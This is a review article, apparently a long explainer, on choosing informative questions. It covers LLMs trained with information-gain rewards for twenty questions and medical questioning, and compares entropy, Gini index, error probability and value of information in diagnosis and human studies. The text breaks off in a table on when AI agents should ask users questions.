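Another approach is to do the heavy calculations during training, so that the model learns to ask informative questions without them. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) call their version ASIG in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They trained two models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, on the game of twenty questions, with 1,000 targets in 20 categories.

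From a given point in a game, the model tries eight different continuations. Training then makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has two parts:

- The expected information gain of the current question, calculated in much the same way as in BED-LLM and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- An outcome score for the current question and the next two, with +5 for a correct guess and −1 for anything else. Later questions count slightly less.

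The model trains on the outcome score alone for the first half of training because it rarely makes specific guesses at first. The outcome score can also outweigh the information gain. It is −1 if none of the three questions is a correct guess and about 0.79 if the third question is.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the models on 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories that they had left out of training:

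| Model and category | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate, but helped the larger one much less. It ran as fast as the untrained model and 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. These success rates can't be compared with those of Choudhury and colleagues, because here the model had to name the target in one of its 20 questions.

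Some of ASIG's improvement comes from guessing earlier. When the target was a fir, the untrained 7B model asked about glossy leaves, variegated leaves and the smell of the crushed plant, and ran out of questions. The trained model established that it was an evergreen conifer, then tried pine, cedar, spruce and fir. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test the two rewards separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to information gain.

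They also tested the models on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice medical question. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14B model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%. This is weak evidence that practice with everyday objects makes a model better at questioning patients. The medical systems MedClarify and ACTMED apply information gain directly to diagnosis.

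### Whose probabilities should set the reward?

BED-LLM and ASIG both calculate information gain from the questioner's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) instead used probabilities from GPT-5 to train a much weaker, small model, Gemma 4 E4B. GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer to a question was for each of 200 animals, and the small model's only reward was the expected information gain under those estimates. The small model also learned to reason before each question.

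The trained model, AR-BED, identified more targets than the original model in all four categories tested: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. Kriz and colleagues also ran BED-LLM on the original model. It did only modestly better than letting that model reason, and in some categories it did worse than the original model without reasoning. BED-LLM took about 40 minutes per game, compared with 39 seconds for AR-BED. They also trained a version of ASIG without its outcome reward, and it improved on the original model only when they let it reason during the games. Information gain calculated from a weak model's own probabilities may therefore be an unreliable guide to which question to ask.

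Better probabilities don't help if the list of hypotheses is wrong. Kriz and colleagues trained one model using 100 varied animals and another using 100 mammals, then asked both to identify animals of all kinds. Asking "Is it a mammal?" had earned the second model no reward in training, because the answer was always yes. The second model identified 16.7% of the targets, compared with 41.3% for the first, and did worse than the first even when the target was a mammal.

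Kriz and colleagues also trained a separate model on games of twenty questions about diseases. It then asked simulated patients in MediQ five questions each, and GPT-5 chose a diagnosis from the answers. In 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not on the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7%, or four more correct diagnoses. In 92 cases from specialties not covered in training, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%, or five more. These gains are larger than ASIG's, but the samples are small and this model was trained on diseases.

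Kriz and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to ask a question that has no immediate gain but makes later questions more useful. They built an artificial problem with 32 diseases and 25 tests, one of which reveals nothing about the disease but shows which of the others will be informative. A model rewarded only for immediate gain didn't learn to use that test first, and identified the disease after five tests in 30.2% of cases. A second model, rewarded for the next step as well, learned to start with that test and reached 75.0%. In ordinary twenty questions, rewarding the next step as well added at most about 0.02 bits per question, so considering only immediate gain seems to work nearly as well there.

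### Results with newer models

Arnould and colleagues repeated their twenty-questions test with two small models from 2026. CA-BED raised GPT-5.4-nano's success rate from 28.8% to 82.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 61.3% to 82.9%. The weaker questioner gained much more, as it did with ASIG. Stronger models may therefore gain less, although GPT-4o improved as much with BED-LLM as some weaker models did.

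*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) tested models in a geography guessing game and found that, without help, those with stronger reasoning had higher information gain per question, especially early in the game.

But good questions don't guarantee a right answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, without using information gain to choose the models' questions. In twenty questions, models that asked more informative questions generally identified more targets, but some with similarly informative questions had very different success rates. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished conversations, the stronger models identified the target more often. Most models narrowed down the possibilities quickly at first, but often struggled to tell apart the few similar candidates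 that remained.

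## Does it matter which measure of uncertainty a question is meant to reduce?

BED-LLM and its relatives score questions by how far they should reduce entropy, but entropy isn't the only number that falls as a questioner becomes more certain. Its two main rivals are:

Gini index = 1 − Σp²

error probability = 1 − the highest p

For the chest-pain prior, the Gini index is 0.635, which is the probability that two unrelated patients with this prior have different diseases. The error probability is 0.50, the chance that the doctor is wrong if she simply names reflux.

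Like entropy, the Gini index is an average surprise. Crupi, Nelson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition* that the index defines the surprise of an event with probability p as 1 − p, instead of Shannon's −log p. As p approaches 0, the surprise approaches 1, while Shannon's version grows without limit.

In DeGroot's terms, each measure belongs to a different decision. Error probability suits a doctor who must name one disease, while the Gini index suits one who must report probabilities and is penalized by the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and the truth.

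### How the three measures differ

With two hypotheses, all three measures are highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one hypothesis is certain. Doubling the Gini index and the error probability gives all three a maximum of 1:

| Probability of the less likely hypothesis | Entropy (bits) | Gini index × 2 | Error probability × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.881 | 0.840 | 0.600 |
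| 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.360 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

As the probability p of the less likely hypothesis falls from 0.5 to zero, error probability falls in a straight line, while the Gini index and entropy follow curves that start flat and get steeper. The slope of the Gini index is 2 − 4p, and the slope of entropy, using natural logarithms, is ln((1 − p) ÷ p). These are close over much of the range. At p = 0.3 the slopes are 0.80 for Gini and 0.85 for entropy. At p = 0.01 they are 1.96 and 4.60, and as p approaches zero the slope of Gini approaches 2 while that of entropy grows without limit. Removing the last traces of doubt therefore reduces entropy much more than it reduces the Gini index.

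The measure of uncertainty can change which test a doctor should choose. Suppose, as an invented example, that a patient has either reflux or muscle strain, and the two are equally likely. A questionnaire gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever the patient has. An endoscopy finds damage in half of patients with reflux and in none with muscle strain.

| Expected fall in | Questionnaire | Endoscopy |
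|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.278 | 0.311 |
| Gini index | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| Error probability | 0.300 | 0.250 |

The endoscopy gives a certain diagnosis for a quarter of patients and leaves the rest with a one-third probability of reflux. The questionnaire always leaves one disease with a probability of 0.80. The endoscopy scores higher only under entropy, because entropy gives extra weight to certainty.

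When there are more than two hypotheses, ruling one out doesn't necessarily bring the doctor close to certainty. Crupi and colleagues used computer searches to find cases in which the measures disagree. In one, three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.50, 0.14 and 0.36. A test that always rules out either the second or the third, leaving the remaining two tied at 0.50, reduces entropy by 0.428 bits and the Gini index by 0.101. A test that rules out nothing but always raises either the first or the third to 0.72 reduces entropy less, by 0.292 bits, but reduces the Gini index more, by 0.158. So eliminating a hypothesis counts for more under entropy, while making one hypothesis stand out counts for more under the Gini index.

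The measures sometimes agree. For the original four diagnoses, asking about meals reduces the Gini index by 0.131 and pressing on the chest reduces it by 0.117, so asking about meals is better by the Gini index, as it is by entropy. Pressing on the chest is better only by error probability.

### Questions that cannot change the leading diagnosis

Suppose the doctor considers a question that patients with a pulmonary embolism answer yes to with probability 0.6 and all other patients with probability 0.1. A yes has a probability of 0.125 and would raise the probability of pulmonary embolism from 0.05 to 0.24, while a no would lower it to about 0.02. The expected information gain is 0.0495 bits, and the expected fall in the Gini index is 0.007.

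The expected fall in error probability is zero. Reflux still leads after either answer, with a probability of 0.40 after a yes and 0.51 after a no. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these probabilities average to the original 0.50. The same happens with any question that can't change the leading hypothesis, because the doctor would make the same diagnosis whatever the answer and so would be right just as often without asking.

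Zero is the correct score if the doctor has one question left and must then name a disease, but it is misleading if more questions will follow. Suppose the doctor could ask two questions like this one, with answers that are independent once the disease is known. Each scores zero at the start. But if the patient says yes to both, the probability of pulmonary embolism rises to 0.65 and overtakes that of reflux, so asking both reduces the error probability by 0.013. A doctor who chose each question by how much it immediately reduced the error probability would have no reason to ask the first.

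Such a doctor would also have no reason to prefer the question about pulmonary embolism to tossing a coin, since both score zero. Sent and van der Gaag (2007), in *On the Behaviour of Information Measures for Test Selection*, argue that error probability is less suitable for choosing medical tests because it is likely to lead to arbitrary choices.

### Choosing tests for oesophageal cancer

Sent and van der Gaag also compared entropy with the Gini index, using a probabilistic network for cancer of the oesophagus, a model that links a patient's condition to the likely results of different tests. They argue that the slope of the Gini index is close to that of entropy over a large range of probabilities, and that the differences outside this range can explain why the two measures sometimes lead to different tests.

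Their experiments with the network supported these arguments. The choice of measure can therefore affect which tests a patient has, even though the curves look similar. But a different test isn't necessarily worse, and two tests with nearly equal scores can easily swap ranks.

### What do people try to reduce?

People can often recognise a good question. In *Why is Toma late to school again?*, Ruggeri, Sim and Xu gave five-year-olds storybooks about a boy who was late for school for various reasons, and asked them which of two questions would be better for finding out why. The children could identify the question with the higher expected information gain.

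Information gain may also explain choices that look illogical. In a task designed by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other." Only the A card and a card showing another number, such as 7, could prove the rule false. Yet in a pooled analysis of experiments, 62% of people chose the equivalent of the 2 card and only 25% the equivalent of the 7. In *Optimal data selection*, Oaksford and Chater propose that people choose the cards they expect to be most informative about whether the rule holds. When Crupi and colleagues repeated the calculation with other measures, many of them, including the Gini index, ranked the cards in the same order as people did, so the task can't show which measure people use.

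In *Finding useful questions*, Nelson (2005) found the same problem in several earlier experiments. In one, people had to identify which of two alien species a creature belonged to, and 196 of 199 chose the question that the experimenters considered better. That question was also better under every measure Nelson tried, including the expected fall in entropy, the expected fall in error probability, and "impact", the average absolute change in the probabilities.

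Nelson then searched for cases in which the measures disagreed, and ran an experiment whose results strongly contradicted another candidate, diagnosticity. Diagnosticity scores an answer by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the answer is under one hypothesis than under the other. If an answer would rule out a hypothesis, the ratio is infinite. Diagnosticity therefore ranks a question that has a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of bringing certainty, and is otherwise useless, above a question that always leaves the questioner 99% sure.

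### The plankton experiments

In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) tried to distinguish the remaining measures. They showed 129 students pictures of plankton, 70% from species A and the rest from species B. Each specimen had two features that varied, such as eye colour and claw colour. The students guessed the species and immediately learned whether they were right. Mastering the probabilities took the typical student between about 700 and 1,100 specimens. The 113 who succeeded then classified 101 more, but could look at only one feature of each.

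A computer chose the probabilities to make the measures disagree as strongly as possible. In one condition, 24% of species B and none of species A had one form of feature F, while 57% of species A and none of species B had one form of feature G.

| | Feature F | Feature G |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of revealing the species with certainty | 7% | 40% |
| Chance of a correct guess after looking | 77% | 70% |
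| Expected fall in entropy (bits) | 0.135 | 0.280 |
| Expected fall in Gini index | 0.076 | 0.120 |

Feature G is more informative, but looking at it never helps a student guess better. It either confirms species A, which was already the best guess, or leaves the two species almost equally likely, with A still just ahead. Of 28 students, 23 preferred F.

Most students also chose the feature that reduced error more in the other three conditions, but the preference weakened or reversed when people received the same probabilities in words and numbers:

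| What the other feature was better for | Chose lower error after experience | Chose lower error from words and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, impact and the chance of certainty | 82% | 27% |
| The same three, with different probabilities | 82% | 30% |
| Impact only | 96% | 65% |
| The chance of certainty only | 97% | 58% |

The figures for words and numbers come from the same students, who answered a questionnaire after the plankton task, and from 85 others. A student's choice in one task didn't predict their choice in the other. With words and numbers, the feature with the higher expected information gain was always more popular, although in the last two conditions the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance.

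Nelson and colleagues then tested how strong the preference for lower error was. When two features reduced error equally, but one was also more informative and could bring certainty, only 12 of 22 students preferred the more informative one. In another condition, one feature reduced error more but could never bring certainty, while the other could. Only 6 of 20 preferred the feature that could bring certainty.

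This is strong evidence about people who have just spent hundreds of trials trying to guess correctly. Error probability was also the right measure for their task, since every correct guess counted equally and they got only one look at each specimen. The evidence doesn't show that a doctor with many questions left would or should use that measure.

An earlier experiment by Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) shows that people sometimes value information that can't reduce error. Participants considered a patient who had one of three diseases, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. One test could confirm the most likely disease but could never make another disease more likely than it. The test's expected information gain is about 0.26 bits, but its expected reduction in the probability of error is zero. Participants rated its usefulness at 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared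 with 0.09 for an irrelevant test. Baron and colleagues considered this kind of preference a bias, because the patient could have only one test before treatment. Nelson points out that whether people look biased can depend on which measure the experimenter chooses.

### One family of measures

Crupi and colleagues tried to find a single measure that would explain all these results. They used a family of entropies introduced by Sharma and Mittal in 1975, which has two adjustable numbers, the order r and the degree t:

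uncertainty = [1 − (Σpʳ)^((t − 1) ÷ (r − 1))] ÷ (t − 1)

If r or t is 1, the formula divides by zero, so we use the value it approaches as r or t gets close to 1.

| Measure | Order r | Degree t |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hypotheses still possible, minus 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shannon entropy (with natural logarithms) | 1 | 1 |
| Gini index | 2 | 2 |
| Error probability | infinite | 2 |

The order of an entropy measure determines how much unlikely hypotheses count. At order 0, every hypothesis that is still possible counts equally, so an answer has value only if it rules one out. At infinite order, only the most likely hypothesis counts.

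The degree determines how much extra credit a question gets for settling the matter completely. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and tells us its suit. Learning the suit reduces entropy by 2 bits, whether we want to know only the suit or the exact card. It reduces the Gini index by 0.75 if we want only the suit, but by 0.058, a thirteenth as much, if we want the exact card.

Some measures in the family can give a question a negative expected value. This can happen when the degree t is less than 2 − 1/r, where r is the order. In one of Crupi and colleagues' examples, a test has a 49% chance of identifying the right hypothesis with certainty and otherwise leaves all three hypotheses equally likely, yet it scores lower than an irrelevant test under a measure of order 20 and degree 0.

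A version of twenty questions shows why the degree matters. Players see a set of equally likely faces and try to find the right one by asking about features such as beards. People tend to ask about features that about half of the remaining faces have. Entropy and every other measure of degree 1 also favour these questions. But every measure of degree 2, including the Gini index and error probability, gives all useful yes/no questions the same score. With 40 faces, asking about beards when 20 faces have one reduces the error probability by 1/40, and so does asking about one particular face. A player who always split the faces as evenly as possible would need 5.4 questions on average, while one who broke the ties by asking about one face at a time would need about 20.

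The Gini index can still favour an even split if we apply it to the answer instead of the faces, because the answer is least predictable when half the faces have beards. Whether we measure the answer or the faces matters with Gini, but not with entropy when answers are noiseless.

Error probability therefore fits the plankton experiments but not this game, and the reverse is true of entropy. Crupi and colleagues found that a measure of order 10 and degree 1.9 can account for both. It behaves much like error probability but slightly favours even splits. It also scores the useful test in Baron and colleagues' experiment higher than the irrelevant one.

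The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many patterns, and the plankton data consist of the majority choice in just eight comparisons. No single setting of those numbers explains every result. For 13 comparisons in which people received probabilities in words and numbers, the best-fitting measures had a higher degree, as if people cared more about reaching near-certainty. Crupi and colleagues also used group results, so we don't know whether any individual follows one measure consistently.

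### How much entropy do medical tests remove?

Doctors already have simpler ways to score a test. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Youden's index is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. For a given patient, Nelson's impact ranks tests in the same order as the absolute value of Youden's index, because both depend on the difference between the rates at which people with and without the disease test positive.

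In *Entropy removal of medical diagnostics*, He, Chong and colleagues (2024) calculated the percentage of entropy that each of 623 diagnostic tools is expected to remove. This percentage is the expected information gain from the tool's result divided by the initial entropy, which is the entropy of whether a patient in the tool's original study had the disease.

The ranking was much like those from existing measures. Its rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.890 with Youden's index and 0.945 with the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it.

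He and colleagues argue that entropy removal can help when one test has higher sensitivity and another has higher specificity. They give three comparisons:

| Condition | Test | Entropy removed | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear in the aorta | CT scan | 87% | 0.97 |
| Tear in the aorta | MRI scan | 81% | 0.93 |
| Collapsed lung | Ultrasound | 82% | 0.94 |
| Collapsed lung | X-ray | 41% | 0.56 |
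| Lung cancer | X-ray | 32% | 0.81 |
| Lung cancer | Low-dose CT scan | 28% | 0.70 |

Youden's index, calculated from the reported sensitivities and specificities, ranks the tests in the same order every time. However, entropy removal also depends on how common the disease is, which Youden's index omits. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.86 always has a Youden's index of 0.72, but it removes 42% of the entropy when half of patients have the disease and only 30% when one in twenty does.

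This makes it risky to compare results from different groups of patients. If 1% of patients had lung cancer, the X-ray and the CT scan in the table would each remove about 34% of the entropy, so the X-ray's reported advantage seems to come mostly from differences in how common cancer was in the data for each test. To choose a test for a particular patient, a doctor should calculate both scores from that patient's prior.

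*Entropy removal of clinical features* (Samadian, Chua and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 405 features from 23 reviews, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory tests and scans. Nearly half removed less than 20% of the entropy. Being male, for example, removed 0.41% of the uncertainty about whether bleeding caused a stroke, while the change in a patient's cardiac output after receiving fluid removed 68% of the uncertainty about whether they had too little fluid in their circulation.

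Samadian and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.89 with Youden's index, this time between the values themselves instead of the ranks. They also divided the features into high and low on each measure:

| | At least 40% of entropy removed | Less than 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's index at least 0.60 | 145 | 32 |
| Youden's index below 0.60 | 9 | 219 |

For 364 of the 405 features (90%), the two measures agreed, with both above their cutoffs or both below. One of the exceptions was a test for heart attacks that had a Youden's index of 0.72 but removed only 27% of the entropy, which Samadian and colleagues attribute to how few of the patients had one. The exact figures need some caution because the article's formula for false negatives uses specificity where it should use sensitivity, though this may be only a misprint.

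Both studies concern whether a patient has one particular disease, so they don't measure how far a finding narrows a list of several. In the chest-pain example, pressing on the chest is expected to give 0.238 bits of information about which of the four causes is responsible. For a doctor who only wants to know whether the patient has acute coronary syndrome, it is expected to remove 0.006 of the 0.610 bits of uncertainty, or about 1%.

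## What should be asked when some mistakes cost more than others?

Entropy, the Gini index and error probability all treat a missed pulmonary embolism as no worse than a missed case of reflux. Suppose the doctor must either refer the patient with chest pain to a hospital or send the patient home. Suppose also that referring someone with a harmless cause carries a loss of 10, sending home someone with a dangerous cause carries a loss of 100, and the right decisions carry no loss.

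The probability of a dangerous cause is 0.20. Sending the patient home therefore has an expected loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20, while referring has an expected loss of 0.80 × 10 = 8. Without asking anything, the doctor should refer the patient, even though the cause is probably harmless.

A question can help if its answer might lead to a cheaper decision. Its value of information is how much the answer is expected to save:

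value of information = expected cost of the best decision now − expected cost of the best decision after the answer

The second cost is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Like expected information gain, the value can't be negative if the doctor's beliefs are coherent, because the doctor can always ignore the answer.

The doctor can ask one of two questions, and the answer to either is always right. If the doctor asks whether the cause is reflux and the answer is yes, the patient can go home at no cost. A no doubles the probability of a dangerous cause to 0.40, so the doctor should refer the patient, at an expected cost of 0.60 × 10 = 6. The two answers are equally likely, so the overall expected cost is 3. If the doctor instead asks whether the cause is one of the two dangerous ones, either answer leads to the right decision.

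| | Is it reflux? | Is it one of the two dangerous causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.722 bits |
| Expected cost after the answer | 3 | 0 |
| Value of information | 5 | 8 |

The two measures rank the questions in opposite orders. The question about reflux splits the probability evenly, but a "no" answer leaves both muscle strain and the two dangerous causes possible. The other question leaves 0.926 bits of uncertainty about the exact disease, but removing that uncertainty would not improve this decision. Even a test that identified the disease would save only 8.

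The doctor's real questions have noisy answers, and their values are much lower:

| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Do meals make the pain worse? | 0.278 bits | 0.60 |
| Does pressing on the chest bring on the pain? | 0.238 bits | 0 |
| Does exertion bring on the pain? | 0.225 bits | 0 |

### Treatment thresholds

Two of these questions have no value because neither answer would change the decision. If p is the probability of a dangerous cause, the doctor should refer the patient whenever 100p is more than 10(1 − p), or when p is above 1/11 (about 0.091). Pressing on the chest would move p from 0.20 to either 0.13 or 0.23, both above the threshold. A no to the question about exertion would lower p to 0.094, still just above the threshold. Only a yes to the question about meals, which would lower p to 0.08, would allow the doctor to send the patient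 home.

Tests also have costs and risks. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat immediately, or test first and act on the result. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only if it is between the two.

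Suppose a blood test for dangerous causes is right 90% of the time, whether the cause is dangerous or harmless, and costs 1. If the doctor follows the result, the expected cost is

1 + 0.1 × 100p + 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 2 + 9p.

Acting on the test result has a lower expected cost than sending everyone home if p is above 0.022, and a lower expected cost than referring everyone if p is below 0.42. With the chest-pain prior, the test reduces the expected cost from 8 to 3.8.

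If the test were free, the range would be wider, but the test would still be worthless outside it:

| Probability of a dangerous cause | Expected information gain about whether it is dangerous | Value of the free test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.049 bits | 0.82 |
| 0.091 (the threshold for referral) | 0.195 bits | 7.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.358 bits | 5.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.531 bits | 0 |

The test gives the most information when a dangerous cause and a harmless one are equally likely. But a negative result would then lower the probability of a dangerous cause only to 0.10, and the doctor would still refer the patient. The test is most valuable at the threshold for referral, where the doctor is fairly sure the cause is harmless but can't decide whether to refer.

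*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes a patient with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, who has a 0.90 probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 0.98 and a normal one lowers it to 0.76. Most physicians would start treatment at probabilities well below 0.76, so the result can't affect whether they do. The test still has an expected information gain of about 0.084 bits, calculated from the chapter's error rates.

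The thresholds depend on how the doctor reads the test. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the usual derivation assumes fixed error rates, although many tests give a number and the best cutoff depends on the prior probability. In the last row of the table, a doctor who counted only very low readings as negative might find some patients who could safely go home. Assuming a fixed cutoff therefore leads to too little testing.

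### Cheap questions first, costs later

Value of information is easy to calculate for one question and two decisions, but much harder when a doctor has dozens of questions and must plan for every sequence of answers. Gorry and colleagues faced this problem with a program for acute kidney failure, published in 1973, that considered 14 possible causes, 27 questions, three invasive tests and eight treatments. *Simple Probabilistic Reasoning*, a set of lecture notes from the Harvard-MIT Division of Health Sciences and Technology, puts the number of possible sequences at about 10⁶⁰. About 10³⁰ remain even if no action is repeated and all questions come before the tests and all tests before the treatments.

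The program therefore used information gain to choose among the low-risk questions. It began with about 2.5 bits of uncertainty about the cause, and after each answer it looked for the question expected to leave the least entropy. Once one cause reached a probability of 95%, the program switched to a full decision analysis, which weighed the harms and benefits of the invasive tests and treatments.

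For that second stage, the program scored an improvement in the patient's condition at 5,000, no change at −2,500 and a decline at −5,000. Steroids had a 60% chance of helping a patient with acute tubular necrosis, a common form of kidney damage, and a 20% chance of each of the other two outcomes, so their expected score was 1,500. Their expected score was −3,625 for functional kidney failure, the most likely cause at the start. An X-ray of the kidney's arteries, which involved inserting a tube at the thigh, carried a penalty of 500 to 800 points on the same scale.

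This order makes sense, since a poor question wastes a minute while a needless biopsy can injure someone. The switch at 95% is harder to defend. Suppose a patient with chest pain has acute coronary syndrome with probability 0.60 and pulmonary embolism with probability 0.40. Both call for referral, so the program has no reason to keep asking until one diagnosis reaches 95%. The program could also switch too early if the remaining 5% belonged to a very dangerous condition that another quick question could rule out.

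The computer scientist Peter Szolovits later rebuilt the program. In *Differential Diagnosis*, an MIT lecture, he recalls that the original "didn't work terribly well". Its probabilities were poor estimates, and its three outcomes didn't show how much better or worse a patient became.

An earlier version of the program weighed costs at every step. *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (Gorry, 1972) reports that this version agreed with kidney specialists in over 90% of cases. But Gorry considered these evaluations strongly biased in the program's favour, because the short, rigid lists of diseases, tests and treatments made a simple search effective. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't show whether using information gain for the low-cost questions did any harm.

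### Information per unit of cost

Another compromise is to include the cost of each test from the start. *Test Selection Measures* (Glasziou and Hilden, 1989) developed an information-to-cost ratio as a quasi-utility, an easier substitute for the real utility. Suppose asking about meals costs 1, while a scan that reliably separates dangerous causes from harmless ones costs 60. The question has an expected gain of 0.278 bits per unit of cost and the scan 0.012, so the doctor should ask about meals first.

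The diagnostic program Iliad used a ratio of this kind. Guo (1993), in *Development of the New Best Information Algorithm for a Medical Expert System*, explains that Iliad set the cost of a question about the patient's history at $1 and of a physical examination finding at $2, and used a hospital's actual charges for laboratory tests. In simulated cases, a version based on Shannon's measure reached diagnoses at significantly lower cost than the existing version, which used likelihood ratios. It did so by asking for more history and physical examination findings before ordering tests.

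The ratio has two weaknesses. The doctor can't use it to decide when to stop asking questions, because every informative question has a positive ratio, however little the question matters. It also gives every disease the same importance, as entropy does.

To address the second problem, Glasziou and Hilden weighted diseases by relative importance. In the chest-pain example, evidence that separates acute coronary syndrome from muscle strain would then count for more than evidence that separates reflux from muscle strain. But someone has to choose the weights, which brings back part of the problem that using information gain was supposed to avoid.

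Weighting diseases by harm also leaves out the doctor's decisions. *Using value of information to guide evaluation of decision supports* describes a score for diagnostic tools that multiplies the probability of each disease by the harm a prompt diagnosis would prevent, adds up the results, and subtracts the cost of the tests. If this score is taken literally, no test can be expected to raise it. The expected probability of each disease after a test equals its probability before, so the expected weighted sum stays the same and the test's cost lowers the total. A test has value only because the doctor can respond differently to different results.

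### Why not always use the value of information?

The strongest practical reason is that costs are hard to state. In *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, Szolovits calls constructing them "a very difficult task, both in principle and in practice". He gives an example, with invented numbers, of a patient with gangrene who can have his foot amputated now or try medicine first and risk losing the leg or dying. The patient rates life without the foot at 850, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1,000. Medicine then has an expected score of 871.5, against 841.5 for immediate amputation. If the patient had rated it at 900, immediate amputation would have scored 891 and been the better choice. Szolovits adds that people's answers to such hypothetical questions often change when they face the real decision.

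However, a doctor can sometimes choose a question without knowing exactly how bad each mistake would be. A reliable answer about whether the cause is dangerous is more useful than one about reflux, no matter how bad the two mistakes are, because it always leads to the right decision. To choose between these questions, the doctor only needs to know which decision has to be made.

The value of noisy questions depends more on the exact costs. If sending a dangerous case home cost 50 instead of 100, asking about exertion would go from worthless to worth 3.45, more than the 2.60 for asking about meals. A doctor who isn't sure of the costs can repeat the calculation over a plausible range. If the best question changes across that range, its advantage depends on figures that nobody knows.

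Costs also differ between people. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original threshold model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values. Gorry's program had a similar problem. Two specialists each supplied it with probabilities and utilities, and the program agreed with the specialist whose judgements it was using more closely than the other specialist did.

Information gain ignores patients' values, so a doctor who uses it doesn't have to choose between them. But the doctor would then ask the same question of a patient who dreads hospital and one who dreads a missed heart attack. If the patient is in the room, the doctor can ask which they fear more.

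Another objection is that the immediate value, like the expected fall in error probability, can be zero for questions that matter only in combination. Pressing on the chest and asking about exertion are each worth zero alone but 0.84 together, because if pressing brings on the pain and exertion doesn't, the probability of a dangerous cause falls to 0.06, low enough to send the patient home. Information gain gives each a positive score, but it has the same weakness with other pairs, such as the coded hospital report and its key.

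But a positive score doesn't make a question useful. Suppose the doctor can ask two questions. Both measures recommend starting with meals, and then they part:

| Second question chosen by | If meals make the pain worse | If they don't | Total saving from both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | Press on the chest | Ask about exertion | 0.60 |
| Value of information | Ask about exertion | Refer without asking more | 2.64 |

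The second questions chosen by information gain would not change the doctor's decision. If the patient answered yes to the question about meals, the doctor would send the patient home whatever pressing on the chest revealed. If the patient answered no, the doctor would refer the patient whatever the answer about exertion.

The doctor could instead measure entropy over only the distinction that matters, dangerous or harmless. The question about exertion then has the highest expected gain at the start, 0.166 bits, compared with 0.069 for meals and 0.009 for pressing on the chest. If the patient says no about exertion, the best next question is about meals. This plan also saves 2.64, without using the costs to choose the questions. It would also lead the doctor to the pair worth 0.84, because each of those questions gives some information about danger. The doctor still needs the costs to decide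 whether to refer and when another question isn't worth asking.

### When should an AI agent ask its user?

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, faces a similar choice when a user's request is vague. Asking for every detail is annoying, but guessing can lead to the wrong action. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents decide as follows:

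1. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or each disease the patient might have.
2. It proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers and predicts how likely each answer is.
3. For each possible answer, it estimates the probabilities again. The program uses them to find the best action and its expected utility.
4. The program subtracts a fixed cost from each question's value and asks the one with the highest positive result. If none is positive, the agent acts.

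Dong and colleagues tested this in four settings. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. It also had to recommend flights after seeing a user's earlier choices, and shop for products from descriptions with missing details. The reward affects how long the agent should keep asking. If it is 90% sure, an answer that removes all doubt raises the expected reward by 0.1 in the animal game and by 1 in the diagnosis game.

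The main comparisons were with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, stopped when they felt ready, or stopped at a chosen level of confidence. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.05 per question, some of the results for animals and diseases were:

| Method | Animals identified | Diseases identified | Average questions (animals, diseases) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions every time | 60% | 78% | 10.0, 10.0 | 8.30 |
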